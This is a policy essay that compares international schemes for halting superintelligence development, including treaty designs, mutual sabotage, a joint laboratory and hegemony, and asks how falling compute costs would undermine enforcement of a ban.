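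### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The team estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the two would have to restrain the rest of the world as well as each other.

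The coalition would measure each training run, the process that produces or improves an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model even on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so the coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would look for such research through interviews and whistleblowers.

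Most of the checking would concern AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring power use and following up tips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives more exact rules for a similar plan. States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (around $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection.

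This limit fits the limits on training fairly well. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. But a hundred such clusters joined together could perform 10²⁴ in two weeks. They would cost about $50 million, and the chips would draw little more than a megawatt, so a government could hide them in an ordinary industrial building. A government that wanted to surpass the largest models of 2025 with the same methods would have to hide much more hardware, because those models took over a hundred times as much computing.

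The two plans differ over who decides. In *An International Agreement*, an Executive Council governs the coalition with help from a technical body. The council starts with only the United States and China as members, so neither can outvote the other. The draft on the book's website sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and a simple majority can order an inspection or change the computing limits. If only ten members attended, the minimum needed for a vote, six could tighten the limits over the objections of both Washington and Beijing. In an emergency, the agency's director, acting alone, could tighten them for thirty days.

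The website's draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which avoids arguments about motives. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan avoided the same arguments about uranium mines.

Both plans leave punishment to states rather than an international army, while the agency's divisions would track chips, monitor how people use them and control research. *An International Agreement* starts with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and goes as far as disrupting the offender's AI development if necessary. A note in the draft from *If Anyone Builds It* compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and adds that states must treat it accordingly, which strongly suggests a readiness to use force.

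The United States and China could together stop a forbidden project started by Brazil. But if the United States started one, any serious coercion would have to come from China, though other countries might support it diplomatically.

The treaty would make this easier in two ways. American chips would sit in declared facilities under inspection, so a breach would probably begin with the Americans expelling inspectors or with chips going missing, and either would warn China. China would also know which buildings to attack. But that knowledge could keep the United States from signing. As Coe and Vaynman argued about Iraq, inspections can show an enemy where to strike.

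### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can restrain each other without a treaty. If one of them tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

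The threat of attack works without a common judge because each government relies on its own spies, makes its own decision and carries out its own attack. It also works against the strongest power, as long as a rival can still hack or bomb that power's data centres.

However, the threat is mainly a response to a dash for dominance, so it may not produce a halt. Two rivals that advanced side by side might never give each other a reason to attack. In November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of vastly smarter AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) If Wang is right, a threat that allows both countries to build such AI at the same pace offers little protection.

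The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals might not detect a push for dominance in time. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't detect a better algorithm running inside it. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that even the companies building a model may not know in advance when it will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

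False alarms would be at least as dangerous. Suppose a real dash for dominance happens in one year out of twenty, and spies notice it 80 per cent of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. About seven alarms in ten would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects on the soil of a nuclear power, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

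A defender of the strategy could answer that large AI projects employ thousands of people, any of whom might be a spy, and that a government may hold back because it is unsure how much its rival can see. This is plausible for a big project, but the same uncertainty might lead a government to move its data centres underground or hide its best work, which would make the next alarm even harder to interpret.

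### One laboratory for the world

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider an international monopoly as another way to govern advanced AI. The best-known proposal for one is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

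The proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, like the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, offers states a share in the technology in return for giving up their own programmes. A government might accept that more readily than a complete halt, because it would still benefit from any medicines and profits the technology produced. But the members would still need to track chips and inspect data centres to make sure nobody else was doing the banned work. The three writers deliberately leave open how to enforce the ban and whether governments would agree to it.

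Governments would also be tempted to seize the laboratory. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a government that seized the computers holding them would have the finished product at once, whereas a country that took over an atomic plant would still have had to build a bomb. The members could keep copies in several countries so that nobody had the only one, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

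MIRI's researchers oppose anyone building superintelligence for now, even an international body, because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. If they are right, a monopoly could end the race and still cause the catastrophe. If they are wrong, whoever runs the consortium might control a system powerful enough to make them a singleton. Waltz's warning about fighting over a central agency would then apply, since no government could safely let a rival take over the consortium.

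### One power on top

According to *An International Agreement*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 to race ahead while slowing opponents. American policy now takes a similar approach, though not to bring about a halt. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

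Limits on chips can slow China's AI development, but they have not stopped it. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, yet MIRI's team put China's leading AI company only about six months behind the Americans in 2025. The United States would need a far larger advantage to impose a halt, and the most obvious way to get one would be to build the AI that the halt is supposed to prevent. The United States would then be a hegemon, and nobody could make it stop its own AI development.

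| Arrangement | Who detects a breach? | Who decides? | Who compels? | Could anyone compel the strongest member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition | A technical body and each power's own intelligence agencies | The United States and China together | States, starting with sanctions | Only its main rival |
| Agency with a 15-seat council | The agency's inspectors and its member states | A majority, with no veto | States | Only its main rival, perhaps with the majority's support |
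| Mutual sabotage | Each power's own spies | Each power for itself | Each power for itself | Yes, while its data centres are open to attack |
| Joint monopoly | Inspectors and member states | The consortium's members | The members | Only the other members, and perhaps not after it had seized the laboratory |
| One dominant power | Its own spies | That power | That power | No |

If the United States or China broke the halt, every arrangement except dominance would rely largely on the other superpower for enforcement. A treaty would not change that, but it could give the other superpower earlier and more reliable evidence of a breach and a better chance of persuading third countries to join in sanctions. This improves on mutual sabotage, where there are no inspectors to correct a government's mistaken suspicion of its rival.

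### Would a ban be world government under another name?

Some critics think a lasting AI ban could not work without a world government. In a 2023 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that sustaining an indefinite pause might take something like a worldwide police state. Craig argues that only a state could search thoroughly enough for hidden nuclear weapons. The same argument would also apply to hidden AI projects if a single one of them could be decisive.

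Other critics, such as Thiel, fear that a ban would lead to a world government even if nobody intended one. President Trump has made a political version of this objection, with VOA quoting him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

If these objections are right, a ban would fail as a treaty and could succeed only by becoming a government. To answer them, supporters of a ban need an arrangement that can stop both great powers without having authority over them.

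MIRI's coalition would be such an arrangement if it worked. It would not be a world government, because no higher authority would rule the United States and China. Each would keep to the ban because it feared the AI or the other's response. But about 190 other countries would face a power above them. A country that never agreed to the ban could suffer sanctions or sabotage for breaking rules that Washington and Beijing had written. Its citizens might reasonably find this worse than a world government in which they had a vote.

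The 15-seat agency comes closer to a government because its majority could make rules for everybody, including the great powers. It would still have a limited purpose, and it would be weak because it would have no forces to use against a member that ignored it. Critics who think treaties fail have most reason to worry about this design if the agency never acquires such forces, but acquiring them would strengthen the case of critics who fear tyranny.

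MIRI's team admits that its proposal "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but thinks the risk is smaller than on the present course. It lists mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of letting AI development continue. It also says the research bans would be narrow and that people could still train small models without permission.

Counting chips in warehouses would intrude less on ordinary life than Bostrom's freedom tags. The research ban is more worrying, because officials would have to decide which ideas about AI people may work on and question scientists to enforce the decision. A government that already jails inconvenient academics could misuse this power, so a ban could make some countries less free even if it never led to a world government. The danger would grow if the ban had to cover smaller and smaller computers.

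### Why would the two powers refuse?

Chatham House thinks a binding agreement on AI is close to impossible under present conditions. The American government can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training methods or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each government also fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

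The point about China is a serious problem for the draft from If Anyone Builds It. For every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a government would have to hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could also ask for copies of the model. Since the draft counts further training of an existing model as a training run, this seems to include new versions of a country's best AI. The agency promises strong security and would not share the information unless it found a violation, but China and the United States would both have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets. Countries would more readily accept a treaty that relied only on counting and monitoring chips, but they could also evade it more easily.

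Chatham House's explanation of the American position is less convincing. Congress can restrain American companies but not Chinese laboratories. If Washington is as worried about Chinese AI as Bessent suggests, a treaty could help by restraining those laboratories too. The administration seems to believe that staying ahead will protect the country better than a treaty would.

Enforcing a halt would also face practical obstacles. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than large private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators usually depend on what companies choose to tell them. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is and which experts to believe, so a country accused of breaking a halt could easily dispute the evidence. Chatham House expects lasting rules only after a crisis has made inaction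 clearly worse than cooperation.

MIRI's team agrees that the political will for a ban does not exist. It wants a treaty text ready for when governments change their minds, and has suggested steps toward the full agreement. This preparation is sensible and answers part of Bostrom's worry about how long governments take to build institutions. But it only helps if the crisis comes early enough and leaves the two governments able to cooperate. A cyberattack by an American AI on China, or by a Chinese AI on the United States, might be more likely to lead to war than to a treaty.

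### What happened in 2026?

Calls to slow down grew during the year. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in a September essay Amodei asked companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Later that month Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

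On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a sequel to the September one. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that smaller research projects were continuing. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

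Neither company proposed MIRI's ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, not only on whether they build it. He thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants federal law to require independent testing, outside evaluators working within the companies, and a limit on how fast AI systems can build their own successors. Such a law could not bind Chinese companies, but it would give the American government inspectors and legal powers it would need to keep its side of any treaty.

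Senior Chinese experts responded coolly. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal, which cited the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, but their remarks suggest that an American company's decision to wait does not by itself persuade China to do the same.

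The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

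The two countries' declared aims were modest. Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November for a summit of Pacific countries, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A warning channel can stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not show whether either was secretly training a larger model.

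Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi had asked for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA points out that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

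A promise to keep humans in control of missile launches is easy to make, because few leaders want a machine to start a war without asking them. But it is hard to check, since an outsider can't tell from a launch whether an officer thought about the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. It also doesn't require either country to stop developing anything.

Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He gave no details, and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Leaders who believe that will put a very high value on successfully breaking out of a ban, which makes a ban between rivals much harder to sustain.

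It is unclear what happened to the promised November round. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but in early December The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. Gong wanted the two governments to agree first on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

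## Would a ban without a world authority hold as AI gets cheaper to build?

Proposals for halting frontier AI assume that only a government or a very large company could build the forbidden system, which is roughly true for now. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small town uses. Data centres that big are hard to hide, so a ban mainly has to restrain the few states and companies that can build them. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on controlling uranium in a similar way.

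But a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. If it falls far enough, the ban will have to cover anyone with a few good computers.

### How fast is the need for computing falling?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell to roughly a third each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems.

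In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 tests on a single scale and estimated that better methods multiply the efficiency of AI training by about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is so wide because separating the effect of better methods from that of more computing requires families of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series. Using one family alone gives an estimate of 4, and using another gives 20.

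The highest estimate instead measures how quickly the minimum computing needed to match a score falls once some model has reached it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that this minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year, with a weighted average of nearly 60. He expects the true figure to be about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 200. Catching up is easier than going first, because latecomers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

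Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the estimate of 6, objected that Scher's method is unreliable because it gives about 2 times a year at one level of capability and 30,000 at another. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests. But Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimates 10 times a year, though its writer presents this as a rough guess that might change.

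Which rate matters depends on when the ban starts. The rates for catching up apply once somebody has built the dangerous system and others can use it. If the ban starts before anyone has built one, the first builder has no such system to copy, so those rates probably overstate the problem. This is a good reason to start a ban early.

### Five years of cheaper training

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, somewhat fewer than the largest models of 2025 took. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same system will take about 4 × 10²³ operations after five years (10²⁶ / 3⁵). If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the system will take about 1.3 × 10²².

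The table shows what this would mean for someone who wants to finish training in 90 days, using H100 chips that run at half their theoretical speed and are bought at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed | Cost of chips | Who could afford them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | $800 million | Most governments, several hundred large companies, the very richest individuals |
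| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 107 | $3.3 million | Nearly any government, many universities, tens of thousands of companies, millions of rich people |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 | $125,000 | Hundreds of millions of people, if they sold their homes |

The last column is a rough guess and considers only money. A builder also needs data, engineers and computing for failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from MIRI's team, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. But more people could copy a published method, since that takes less skill than inventing one.

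At Scher's 20 times a year, a single chip could do the whole job in less than a day.

The treaty's limits would soon be far too loose. At either of the lower rates, training the dangerous system would take fewer than the 10²⁴ operations at which the proposal bans training outright. With a sixfold fall each year, it would take barely more than the 10²² at which training starts to need permission. The coalition could lower both limits, but it would also have to lower the limit on how many chips people may run unmonitored, which starts at 16 H100s. To keep up with a threefold fall each year, that limit would have to drop to a single H100 in two and a half years. In about four years, it would have to cover a top gaming card, which is roughly a fifth as fast.

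### Would a ban slow the decline?

These rates come from years when companies could research whatever they liked and the computing power used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, both of which a ban would try to stop.

The best evidence that this would matter comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. At small scales they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of the computing of the older design to reach a low standard of performance, and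 about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on the size of training runs would stop developers from getting the full benefit of such methods. It would also make new ones harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests.

However, these experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs. American smugglers similarly favoured spirits over beer during Prohibition because a lorry could carry more alcohol that way.

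Epoch AI thinks much of the progress in AI came from better training data, and that this is the more likely reason models recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. A cap on compute would do less to slow progress that comes from better data. A ban would probably slow the fall in the cost of building AI, but nobody knows by how much.

### Limits on chips, publication and research

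Limits on chips are the easiest to enforce because so few factories can make the most advanced ones. MIRI's team considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose the milder plan of inspections so that people could keep using today's AI.

A limit on chips delays a secret project only once. If it cuts the computing the project can get by a factor of ten, the delay is about two years when the computing needed to build the AI falls threefold each year, and about 15 months when it falls sixfold. The limit also gets harder to enforce as the computing needed falls, because the relevant chips are then in ordinary computers that people already own.

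Limits on publication can slow copying, but they don't stop other people from making the same discovery. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had a misleading figure for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 model within months of its release.

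Restricting research would do the most to slow the decline in how much computing it takes to build AI, and MIRI's team gives three reasons for such restrictions. Ordinary progress would steadily lower the amount of computing that inspectors have to look for. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once (about two, for the transformer). Finally, somebody might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

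The coalition would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and would also keep a list of approved methods for any training run large enough to need permission. If inspectors found an unlisted method in such a run, they would know that somebody had done forbidden research.

A ban without a world authority could work well against companies, which need many employees and large tests. It would work less well against a few people with a good idea and a small computer, who would never ask for permission. Enforcing it would also get much harder if existing AI systems became good enough to do the research themselves. MIRI's team accepts that governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

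### Decades or years?

MIRI's team wants a halt that could last for decades. The next table shows how long it would take for the number of operations needed to train a system to fall from 10²⁶ today to 10²², at which point the proposal would let anyone train it without asking.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 3 years |
| 6 times | 5 years |
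| 3 times | 8 years |
| 2 times | 13 years |
| 1.5 times | 23 years |
| 1.2 times | 51 years |

The treaty proposal uses 3 times a year. About a month later, Scher, one of its four authors, published his much higher estimate for catching up. If that estimate applied, the ban would reach this point in three years instead of eight.

A delay of several years looks achievable if governments control chips and the ban slows research somewhat. For a ban to last more than twenty years, the cost of building AI could fall by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, with no sudden drops. That would take research restrictions that worked in nearly every country. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research for decades, but that research usually needs materials that inspectors can look for, while much AI research needs only a computer.

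A shorter ban could still be worth having. MIRI's team thinks five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

### Who would police the small groups?

As long as building dangerous AI requires large sites, rival governments can watch each other's. Once a few computers are enough, each government has to find hidden groups among its own people. It might register sales of powerful chips, question researchers, or require every new computer to report what it is running. These measures would be milder than Bostrom's Panopticon, but they would still put ordinary homes and offices under surveillance. MIRI's team doubts that monitoring home computers is possible and says it is "certainly not morally desirable".

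The police would have to stop almost every attempt to build the banned system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a thousand groups in the world could build it, and each has a one in a thousand chance of trying in any given year. That makes about one attempt a year. If the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded within ten years would be about 10 per cent. If they stopped 90 per cent, it would be about 63 per cent. Even a group with no malicious intent might try, because it believed its system was safe.

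Punishing people afterwards would not be enough either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, which most of his profession considered unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year, but the girls had already been born.

Cooperating states would not need a central authority for most of this policing. A world government would have to find the same groups by the same methods, and it would probably rely on local police to do so. States already press each other to police their own citizens. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no power to arrest anyone. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, whose banks then find it harder to do business abroad, and most of the world has adopted its rules. Finding the criminals has been much harder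 than passing the laws. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered money.

Cheap AI would also greatly increase the number of governments that have to enforce the ban. In the earlier example, twenty states that were each 99.9 per cent reliable in any year had an 82 per cent chance of all holding back for ten years. If all 193 UN members had to police their own territory and were equally reliable, the chance of all of them succeeding for ten years would be under 15 per cent. Some governments would be willing to enforce the ban but too weak to do it, especially during a civil war. Richer countries could send them money and investigators, much as they helped pay to close Russia's factories under the Montreal Protocol.

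A great power that chose not to look for banned AI projects would be a much bigger problem. Western governments have long accused Russia of tolerating ransomware gangs that attack only foreigners. A government could tolerate an AI project in the same way and deny knowing about it. The treaty proposal makes each state responsible for training by anyone in its territory, but a rival would have trouble telling whether the state was running a secret programme or had failed to enforce the ban, and might not risk a war over a few computers in a rented office.

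A central authority would have an advantage here if its own investigators could search in the United States and China without either government's permission. But they would need access to almost any building with a computer in it, and somebody would have to make both governments let them in.
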